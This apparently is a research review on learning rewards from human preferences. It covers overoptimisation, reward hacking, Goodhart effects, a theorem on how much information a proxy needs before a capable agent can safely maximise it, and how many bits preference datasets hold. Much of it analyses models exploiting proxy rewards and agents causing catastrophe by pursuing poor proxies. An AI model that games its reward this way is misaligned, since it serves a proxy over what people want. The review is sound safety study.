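Comparisons do not provide enough information to apply every rule. Adding 3 to all of group 3's rewards would change none of its labels, but it would make the friendly answer best for the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages give the same ranking whatever constants are added to each group's rewards. Comparisons therefore cannot support the worst-off rule, even if the rule is fair. Asking everyone whether each answer is acceptable could provide a common reference point,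 if people understood "acceptable" the same way.

Averages also depend on a convention, because the Bradley–Terry model measures reward in units set by the noise in people's answers. People who answer more consistently therefore appear to have stronger preferences. If group 2 answered a third as consistently, perhaps because its members were in a hurry, its fitted reward gaps would shrink to a third of their size. The formal answer would then have the highest average, at 1.2 against 1.1 for the friendly one. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish weaker preferences from less careful answers, so averaging fitted rewards gives careful annotators more weight.

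Shirali and colleagues regard equal weights as the natural default, but they call the choice of rule a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by letting the AI give different people different answers. This works well for the length of a summary, but not when one person's answer affects others, as when someone asks for help writing a joke that will offend a tenth of its audience.

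## How much information a reward needs before it can be optimised hard

A proxy reward can rank most answers correctly and still give its highest score to a bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example in which a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt. The proxy is 60% intended reward and 40% a superficial feature that is strongest in the third answer.

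| Answer | How often the model gives it | Intended reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

When two random answers differ, the proxy ranks them correctly 92% of the time. A random answer has an average intended reward of 0.74. Drawing four answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward raises the average to 0.84. With 20 draws it falls to 0.73, slightly worse than a random answer, and with 100 it is 0.47, because answer 3 is nearly always drawn and kept. Correcting this mistake takes many labels, since answer 3 appears in only 4% of random comparisons.

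### Overoptimisation in language models

This rise and fall is called overoptimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a higher proxy reward early in training usually means a better answer. Heavier optimisation moves the model towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for the intended reward. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, the gold reward rose and then fell. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by a similar amount, and their gold reward peaked at a similar distance. Adding a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably increase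 the gold reward. A penalty can still stop training before the gold reward declines.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

gain = x(u − v ln x),

where x is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and u and v depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks at ln x = u/v − 1 and returns to zero at ln x = u/v. On this curve, a developer who uses about 7.4 times the best KL budget ends up with a model no better than the original. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits methods that train the AI directly on labels, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

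### The premises of the specification theorem

In these experiments, overoptimisation produces worse answers. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy consider a more dangerous case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about the intended reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise the proxy.

Their proxy scores outcomes. An outcome is everything that happens after the agent starts work. For a coding agent, it includes all future requests, test logs and usage data. The score doesn't depend on the actions that lead to an outcome, which is what "consequentialist" means in the title. Developers can write the proxy as code, learn it from data or combine the two, but they must fix it before the agent learns about its environment.

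The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. This assumption excludes agents that stop early, stay close to familiar behaviour or misjudge what their actions will do.

The intended rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. The rewards are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

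The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can produce it. Developers do not know the environment in advance, so the theorem averages attainability over the environments they consider possible. A precise outcome, such as one exact sequence of requests and logs over ten years, has a very low average attainability.

Two baselines describe what happens without information about the intended reward. The contemporary value is the average intended reward of the best policy someone could choose without information about the environment or the intended reward. Such a policy is likely to be simple and leave most of the world as it is. The primordial value is the average intended reward that a fully capable agent achieves when its proxy contains no information about what people want.

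The last premise is that the primordial value is much lower than the contemporary value. People have spent a long time improving the world, and an agent that skilfully pursues an unrelated goal may destroy those improvements, while an agent that does little leaves them in place. The safety threshold lies between these two values, and an average intended reward below the threshold counts as a catastrophe.

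### A toy case

Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being good (reward 1) and is otherwise bad (reward 0). Each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and all these events are independent. To see how much information the proxy needs, suppose each outcome has a random ticket number from 1 to 1,000. After the developers fix the proxy, the environment draws one number, and only outcomes with that number are attainable.

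The agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. The developers have therefore made 1,000 choices in advance, one for each number, but the agent will use only one of them.

A choice made without information about the rewards is good 1% of the time. If the proxy raises this to 50% for one number, then by the data processing inequality it has at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes with that number, which is the KL divergence between a 50% coin and a 1% coin. If the choice is always good, the minimum is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, the information needed to pick out one outcome in a hundred.

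Because rewards are independent, information about the outcomes of one choice does not help with the others, so the bits needed for each choice add up. An agent that reaches a good outcome half the time needs a proxy with at least 1,000 × 2.33 = 2,330 bits. The developers cannot reduce this total by concentrating on some choices and neglecting the rest. The KL divergence is convex in the success rate, so uneven success rates require at least as many bits as a uniform rate with the same average.

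### Theorem 1 and the number of bits

The general theorem has the same form. Scale the rewards so that no outcome is worth more than 1. Let T be the safety threshold and a the highest average attainability of any outcome. Let b be the baseline term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. (The extra half allows for negative rewards.) If the agent's average intended reward is at least T, then

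mutual information between intended and proxy reward ≥ (1/a) × [T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))] bits.

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability b.

The general proof uses the proxy's ranking of outcomes instead of tickets. Averaged over environments, the agent reaches any one outcome with probability at most a, so its average reward cannot exceed the average intended reward of the top 1/a outcomes in the ranking. If a is one in a million, the top million outcomes must therefore have an average reward of at least T, and raising each one's average from b to T takes the number of bits in the brackets. This step assumes that each proxy score equals the expected intended reward given the information in the proxy. Replacing any other proxy's scores with these expectations never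 lowers the agent's average reward and cannot add information, so the bound applies to every proxy.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the expression in brackets again equals 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The table varies one input at a time.

| Threshold T | Baseline term b | Highest attainability a | Minimum bits |
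|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 210,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 740,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 in a million | 29,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

Attainability has by far the largest effect, because the minimum is inversely proportional to it. Nobody has measured any of the three inputs for a real system, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the first two without an agreed scale for the value of the future. The theorem shows how the requirement depends on these inputs, but without their values nobody can calculate the requirement for a particular AI.

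The minimum applies to all the information the proxy contains about the intended reward, so pretraining can supply some of the bits. Also, 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes.

Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they expect much larger numbers. For a coding agent, they suppose that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, which can be far smaller than the number needed to describe a particular one. At a threshold of 0.5, it gives a terabyte per outcome only if the baseline term is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible data stream, since nearly all would be gibberish. However, many of those streams would also be impossible to produce, which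 conflicts with the premise that reward and attainability are independent.

### Generalising across outcomes

The least realistic premise is that the rewards of different futures are independent. If two futures differ only in one line of a log file, people will value them almost equally. Ordinary RLHF also relies on generalising from some answers to others.

Theorem 2 in the same paper weakens this premise. It sorts outcomes into groups and assumes that all outcomes in a group have the same reward and that rewards are independent between groups. The formula for the minimum stays the same, except that a is now the highest average attainability of any group. A group's attainability is the probability with which a capable agent can reach some outcome in it.

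Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. They consider an environment without chance events, in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. A group of similar outcomes is then no easier to reach than any one of its members, so if a is one in a million for outcomes, it is also one in a million for groups.

The minimum is much lower under the opposite assumption, that each outcome is attainable independently of the others in its group. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, at least one outcome in a group of 1,000 is attainable in about one in 1,000 environments, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. In a group of ten million, at least one outcome is almost always attainable, and the minimum is 2.3 bits. Real outcomes probably fall somewhere between the two assumptions, but the theorem does not determine where.

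The bound also depends on the most attainable group. If an agent can reliably shut itself down and leave people to carry on as before, and people value all the resulting futures about equally, those futures form a group with an attainability close to 1. The minimum is then only a few bits, even if every other group is almost unreachable. A proxy that gives its highest score to shutting down would be easy to specify and probably safe, but useless. Developers want to know how many bits a safe and useful proxy needs. They can learn this from the theorem only if the threshold is higher than the value of shutting down, or if no harmless group is easy to reach.

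### Are reward and attainability independent?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that the current state of the world contains information about what people want, because people have shaped the world to suit themselves and evolution has shaped people to suit the world. For instance, people need oxygen, and Earth has oxygen. An agent that is too weak to remove the oxygen can only reach futures that contain some. The outcomes it can attain are therefore better, on average, than arbitrary ones, so the independence premise fails. The premise becomes more plausible as the agent becomes more powerful.

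The same paper reconsiders the baseline of a capable agent with an unrelated goal, which the researchers had used to define catastrophe in an early version of the paper on the theorem. They now call that definition problematic, because its validity depends on facts about the environment that are not obvious. It replaces the two reference points with others. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get from a sequence of events that has nothing to do with their preferences and has the simplest possible description. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if it is at or below

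baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value).

In one of their examples, a human gradually moves the state of a 48-by-48 grid towards a preferred square. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A second example uses the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities from blocks. A random process that filled a billion cells with 440 kinds of block would almost certainly not produce a city anyone wanted, but it would not produce the worst possible city either. Marklund and colleagues want their scale to describe an indifferent agent rather than a malicious one.

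The new definition makes it clearer what counts as a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a capable agent with a poor proxy would cause one. That conclusion still depends on the theorem's assumption that the primordial value is low.

### Limited optimisation

Many current systems do not meet the theorem's assumption of full optimisation. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy the model with fixed parameters, so it does not explicitly maximise a proxy when people use it. The paper on the theorem acknowledges this and leaves open the question of when such systems are safe.

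Its Theorem 3 shows that weaker optimisation can make a poor proxy useful. The agent starts with a set of equally good uninformed policies and chooses each one at random with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × expected proxy reward).

At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward. By the theorem, for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information that lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some positive λ. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

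The proof uses the fact that, as λ rises slightly above zero, the average intended reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between intended and proxy reward across the starting policies. If the proxy is a scaled copy of the intended reward plus independent noise, this covariance is positive on average, so a small amount of optimisation helps. The covariance is also positive in the example with three answers, where picking the best of four improved the result but picking the best of 100 was disastrous.

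However, the theorem proves that a suitable λ exists without showing how to find it, and with very few bits the improvement may be tiny. The proof also uses a convenient proxy, whose errors are unrelated to the intended reward. Human labels may contain shared errors, and a proxy that learned to prefer answers with a hidden flaw could have a negative covariance with the intended reward, in which case even slight optimisation would do harm.

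Whether a KL budget prevents overoptimisation depends on how often the proxy reward has enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are relatively common, some policies within the budget achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful to people than the starting model.

Suppose the proxy overrates one answer in x² by more than x, and a developer moves 1% of the model's probability to answers that it overrates by more than 10,000. This adds at least 100 to the average proxy reward and uses about 0.13 nats of the KL budget. Moving the 1% to answers overrated by more than a million instead adds at least 10,000 and uses only 0.22 nats. The intended reward hardly changes in either case, because the model gives the same answers as before 99% of the time. If the errors followed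 a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving the same probability to equally rare answers would add only about 0.06 and 0.07, respectively.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward's errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty can raise the intended reward without limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about using KL limits with those models. But they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in other fields.

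### Updating the proxy while the agent works

As a further remedy, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep learning what people want after it has started acting. It could get feedback from people on what they see it do, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn about preferences from its environment.

If people in the toy case give feedback only after the environment has drawn a number, the proxy needs information only about the outcomes with that number, and the minimum drops from 2,330 bits to 2.33. The saving is smaller if the agent faces many new situations, because each one requires more feedback. The feedback must also arrive before the agent does anything irreversible, and people must be able to recognise a bad outcome in advance. Marklund and colleagues leave the conditions under which continual updating prevents a catastrophe to future work.

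The experiment by Asghari and colleagues showed that updating saves labels in ordinary RLHF, but new labels alone did not keep training stable. Going back to an earlier version of the model or lowering the learning rate prevented a collapse in performance, but gave worse results than the small bonus in the training signal. The experiment is only weak evidence about agents whose mistakes cannot be undone, because it covered single answers to prompts, where a bad answer uses up one label and does no lasting damage.

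### A ceiling set by labels and the KL budget

The specification theorem concerns an agent with no limit on optimisation. Aouad and colleagues study the more common case, where developers choose both the number of labels n and the KL budget B. They ask how much intended reward the AI can gain over its starting model.

In their model, there is a large pool of possible responses whose intended rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction f of the pool relevant. The developers choose n pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The starting model picks among relevant responses without regard to reward. Whatever method turns the labels into a policy, the gain in average reward is at most

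σ × √(2 × min{B, ln(1 + 2fn)}).

The proof treats the labels and the KL budget separately. For the labels, n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which 2fn are relevant on average. The learner knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore no larger than the average of Z, where Z is the largest amount by which any relevant, compared response exceeds the mean, or 0 if none does. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × excess) over those responses. For a normal distribution, each term in the sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so e^(tZ) averages at most (1 + 2fn) × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

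average of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2fn)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2fn)).

The proof for the KL budget uses a general inequality. If a policy is within KL divergence B of the starting model, the average of any quantity under that policy is at most B plus the logarithm of the average of e^(quantity) under the starting model. Applying this to t times the excess reward shows that the gain is at most B/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ√(2B). Both limits apply at once, so the gain is at most the smaller of the two.

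Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt. With 10,000 comparisons, the labels limit the gain to about 3.3 standard deviations. With a million, the limit is about 4.5, so a hundredfold increase in labels raises it by 37%. Doubling the first limit to 6.5 would take about 80 billion comparisons.

By the same formula, 10,000 comparisons can support a KL budget of 5.3 nats, and a million can support 9.9. These budgets correspond to picking the best of about 540 answers and the best of about 54,000, by the standard best-of-N formula B = ln N − (N − 1)/N. A larger budget cannot raise the ceiling, and an imperfect proxy could do more harm under it. If the budget is smaller, some of the information in the labels goes unused. At 2 nats, for example, the ceiling is 2 standard deviations, and labels beyond the first 320 or so do not raise it.

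Aouad and colleagues construct a method that approaches the ceiling, which shows that the ceiling has the right form. The method concentrates the n comparisons on about √(2n) responses, compares every pair among them, and scores each response by how often it wins. Its guaranteed gain has the same form as the ceiling, with f√(2n) in place of 1 + 2fn. As the dataset and KL budget grow, the two bounds come within a factor of √2, even with Bradley–Terry noise. The gap is wider for datasets of ordinary size. At 1% relevance, a million comparisons give a leading term of 2.3 standard deviations for the guarantee and 4.5 for the ceiling, and the guarantee does not apply below 80,000 comparisons.

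Choosing comparisons after seeing earlier labels could close some of this gap. If the labels contain no errors and the developers know the prompt, they can compare the best response so far with a new one each time, so n comparisons find the best of n + 1 responses instead of the best of √(2n). This would not raise the ceiling for a known prompt, because n comparisons still cannot involve more than 2n responses. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

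### Why one model has a ceiling and the other a catastrophe

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an ideal proxy scores each response by its expected intended reward given the labels. Maximising that score under a looser KL budget never lowers the average intended reward, so the gain rises and then levels off. The decline in intended reward seen in practice must therefore come from non-ideal proxies, such as one that overrates unusual answers because it was trained on few of them.

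In the specification theorem, even an ideal proxy can lead to catastrophe. The difference comes from the assumed starting point. Aouad and colleagues assume that the starting model's responses are no better on average than random relevant ones, so optimisation has no initial advantage to erase. Marklund and colleagues assume that uninformed policies do much better than a capable agent aiming at a random outcome, so an agent with too little information gives up a good default for a poorly chosen target. A chatbot falls between these two cases because its pretrained model writes much better than random text, and a KL budget preserves part of that advantage.

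Both models assume independent rewards, which restricts the conclusions about labels that can be drawn from them. If responses share features, the limit of ln(1 + 2fn) no longer holds. The limit from the KL budget does not require independence. It requires only that each response's reward is normally distributed and that the starting model's response probabilities do not depend on reward.

### Experiments with a simulated annotator

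Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with the number of labels, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, about a third of them on coding, and had a small language model write 600 responses to each. The gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any level of optimisation, up to picking the best of all 8,192.

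Curves of the form constant + slope × √(ln n) fitted peak gold reward well. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √n and 57.1% for a straight line in n. For the larger proxies, it explained 97–99%. Aouad and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced best-of-N selection with a weighting of answers that approximates reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. With Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels, the curve explained 95–96% of the variance for the two smaller proxies.

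The experiments clearly show diminishing returns but are less decisive about the exact curve. A curve in ln n explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy without noise and fitted very slightly better than √(ln n) with noise. For larger proxies with error-free labels, √(ln n) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. The choice matters for long-range forecasts. If both curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the one in ln n predicts about 30% more improvement between 300,000 and 300 million. Because the fits let the constant and slope vary freely, they test the shape of the predicted curve but not the height of the ceiling.

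The good fit does not confirm the mechanism in the proof, either. In the theory, a learner gains only by choosing responses that appeared in the comparisons, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the gains came from generalising to responses that the gold model had never labelled. Aouad and colleagues treat f as a rough stand-in for this generalisation. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed in the four prompts they examined, which makes the fit more impressive as an empirical pattern but harder to attribute to the theorem.

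The simulated annotator makes the task easier than learning from people. As in the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the same reward function produced every label and scored the final answers, and any errors in the labels were independent. If the gold model scored confident writing too highly, a proxy that learned the same bias would have received a higher score for it. With human annotators, that proxy's measured score might keep rising while the reward people intended stayed flat or fell.

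## What bits-per-label estimates imply for RLHF

Few projects report how much information their labels contain, but a label count and an agreement rate are enough for a rough estimate. For typical RLHF datasets, the estimate is a few kilobytes. That would be far too little if the labels had to supply everything a model needs to know about what people want.

### Bit totals for real datasets

Suppose developers collect 200,000 comparisons, as many as Asghari and colleagues gave their conventional method, and two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. If the annotators are equally accurate and err independently, each label carries about 0.364 bits. The total is

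200,000 × 0.364 ≈ 73,000 bits,

or about 9 kilobytes. Three pages of plain text take up the same space on a disk.

The total depends heavily on the agreement rate. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement among its human annotators and compares this with a range of 60–75%. At 60% agreement, 200,000 labels hold about 30,000 bits, and at 80% they hold about 98,000. If some pairs are much harder than others, the estimate for 73% agreement can rise from 73,000 bits to 92,000. The total can never exceed 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, because a yes/no label carries at most one bit.

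Published datasets rarely come with a simple agreement rate. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Annotators pick the best of four answers, so each choice carries up to two bits. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare the dataset with HH, an older one of 169,352 comparisons.

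*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Weighted kappa measures agreement, penalising large disagreements more than small ones, and behaves much like a correlation between two annotators' ratings. If the ratings were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.89 would mean that two annotators agree on the better answer about 85% of the time, which gives 0.59 bits per label.

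*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of legal questions, reports around 80% agreement in a check of 5% of its pairs. That is only about 67 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 90%, and a label could carry between 0.31 and 0.70 bits.

| Dataset | Labels | Most the labels could hold | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 200,000 | 25 kB | 9 kB |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 58 kB | – |
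| HH | 169,352 | 21 kB | – |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (direction of preference only) | 40,476 | 5 kB | 3 kB |
| LegalRewardBench | 1,331 | 0.17 kB | 0.08 kB |

### What lowers the total

Many labels add nothing new about the intended reward because the questions overlap, so adding up bits in this way overestimates how much information the labels provide. Asghari and colleagues matched the conventional method with fewer than 20,000 well-chosen labels, which held at most 20,000 bits. Matching it therefore took no more than 2.5 kilobytes of new information, however much the conventional method's larger dataset contained.

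Labels on easy pairs also provide less information. If the learner is already 90% sure of the better answer in half of the 200,000 pairs, and that confidence is well calibrated, the labels on those pairs carry about 0.14 bits each. The total falls from 73,000 bits to about 50,000.

Labels also carry less information when the preference is weak. By the same conversion from agreement to bits, the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that a strong preference carries about 0.38 bits about the person's settled taste and a slight one about 0.13. This threefold difference is very approximate because the repeat sample had only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models.

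Shared mistakes have a larger effect. If annotators make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, as in the earlier example, 200,000 labels hold only about 33,000 bits about the intended reward.

A dataset can also hold many bits about one aspect of an answer and almost none about another. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they wanted answers to express. Language models' answers varied much less. When models wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, at least one leaned towards traditional rather than secular values only 15% of the time. In the other 85%, a person who wanted a traditional answer could not show that preference by choosing among the four.

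The researchers then trained models to prefer particular values, using GPT-4o as the annotator. With ordinary answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original model about as often as chance. Asking a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%, and the fine-tuned models then won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether models can learn a value from the comparisons, not whether GPT-4o understands that value. It shows that the choice of answers can matter more than the number of labels.

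### How a few kilobytes can steer a large model

A model with nine billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 18 gigabytes. That is about two million times the 9 kilobytes in the worked case, so the labels could not determine every parameter separately. They only have to select among the rewards that are still likely after pretraining.

If a learner initially gives a reward function probability π, singling out that function takes log₂(1/π) bits. In the earlier example with ten features, a learner with no prior knowledge needs 10 bits. If pretraining lets the learner guess each feature correctly 95% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits per feature, or 2.9 bits in total. At 0.36 bits per label, the minimum number of labels needed to remove all the uncertainty falls from 28 to 8.

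Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little information it can take to adapt a real model. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that language models learn most of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly brings it out. To make this precise, the researchers define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then let the program use a pretrained model's weights without counting them towards its length. The reduction in length is the information the model contains about the task.

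No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers searched for short ones, each of which gives an upper bound. They tried three kinds:

- a program that adds a compressed prompt to each question
- a program that contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering
- a program that contains a small set of extra weights to add to the model

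The model itself compresses the prompts and examples, so text it predicts well takes up few bits. Standard software libraries do not count towards the length.

The tasks were grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions whose results a computer can check. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best instruction-following scores required slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

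These programs work because of what the model learned in pretraining. When the researchers started from random weights, the best mathematics score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. For versions that had also gone through the developers' later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. This may be partly because that training had included examples of the mathematics and instruction tasks.

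The 73,000 bits in the worked case are about 17 times the length of the 4,358-bit program, so it is not surprising that a dataset of that size can change a model's behaviour substantially. But a short program can still be hard to find, and developers cannot work out from its length how many labels they would need. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted only the finished program, not the training data and repeated trials used to find it.

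### Why benchmark scores are not intended values

The definition of task complexity needs a scoring rule, since a program counts only if it reaches the target score. A benchmark comes with one, but for intended values the scoring rule is the intended reward, which the developers are trying to learn. They can't search for a short program that scores well on that reward unless they can already measure it.

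Average scores also hide the difficult cases. The 545-byte program still gets 28% of the problems wrong. Raising Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, six percentage points higher, took a program of up to 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long. A shorter program might reach the same score, but it would still be a mistake to assume that the remaining errors can be fixed with as few bytes as the first ones. These errors matter more for a reward than for a mathematics test, because heavy optimisation favours answers that the proxy wrongly scores highly.

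### When pretraining points the wrong way

A confident prior saves labels only if it is right. Suppose each label is right 84% of the time, and a learner wants to be 95% sure whether people want a certain feature. If it starts with an even prior, one answer must lead by two labels. If it starts out 95% sure of the wrong answer, the right answer must lead by four labels, and if it starts out 99.9% sure, by six. The required lead grows slowly because each label multiplies the odds by about five. But if the prior gives the right answer zero probability, no number of labels is enough. A confidently wrong learner that chooses its own questions could also stop asking about the feature because the answer already seems settled.

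Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that correcting such a prior can take far more labels in practice. They studied ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. They had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models based on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair that a single developer trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma.

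To test whether more labels would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped closing. Across their experiments, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. A clear gap also remained in two models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

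A few votes are enough in the calculation because every vote concerns the relevant feature. Most comparisons in a general dataset probably reveal little about whether freedom matters more than love, so 100,000 labels may contain very few bits about it. Ordinary training also uses labels less efficiently than the calculation assumes, so 100,000 is not an information-theoretic minimum. The experiments do not show which family is closer to what people want, and one-word replies are an unusual test. But because the training data were the same, the difference must come from the starting models.

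### Labels from an AI judge

Ten million labels from an AI judge could hold up to ten million bits about the judge's preferences, but no more information about people's values than the judge contains. The judge got that information from its pretraining, the human labels it was trained on and any instructions from its developers.

AI labels can still be valuable, because the judge may have information that the model being trained lacks. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, a small model could learn from the human judgments used to train a much larger judge, without anyone making new ones.

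The same limit applies to reward models. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that a reward model can score any output based on comparatively little human feedback, and that in practice its preferences control what the trained model generates.

Agreement between AI judges is a poor guide to how much their labels reveal about people. *TaP* reports that AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The conversion used for human annotators would give at least 0.70 bits per label. But that conversion assumes independent errors, and models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes.

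The same paper's figures suggest that people and AI judges may also share mistakes. If human annotators are equally accurate, err independently and agree on 80% of pairs, each is right at most 89% of the time, so even a perfect AI judge would agree with them on at most 89% of pairs. *TaP* reports agreement between people and an AI judge as high as 90.3%. The people in that comparison may have been unusually accurate, the judge may have made some of the same mistakes as they did, or, because the figures are so close, the difference could be due to sampling error.

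Judges can also disagree with each other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several preference datasets with an independent reward model and found that the model often contradicted UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. If those pairs have a right answer, at least one judge is wrong on each, but finding out which takes human judgments.

### Written principles

A written principle can convey in one sentence what would take many comparisons to convey. "Never invent a quotation" applies to every answer that contains a quotation, whereas a label on one such answer may reflect its length, its tone or the invented quotation. Annotators for Community Alignment explained 44% of their choices in writing. One annotator praised an answer for recognising that children develop at different rates. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, while the explanation also identifies the feature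 that mattered to the annotator.

By a rough estimate, people can provide much more information per minute by writing principles than by comparing answers. If comparing two long answers takes two minutes and yields 0.36 bits, an annotator supplies 0.18 bits per minute. If writing a 20-word principle takes ten minutes, then at about six characters per word and one bit per character, the writer supplies 120 bits, or 12 bits per minute. That is about 65 times the rate for comparisons. Many of those bits concern wording instead of values, but writing would still provide more relevant information per minute if only a tenth of them concerned values. None of these inputs was measured, and settling on a good principle could take much longer than ten minutes.

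The model interprets the principle using concepts from pretraining. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, explicitly relies on Claude drawing on human concepts by default, because human text was such a large part of its training. A short document can therefore specify a great deal if the model understands words like "honest" and "harmful" as the writers do. If it does not, the document may specify something else, and the writers might not find out until they see the model's behaviour.

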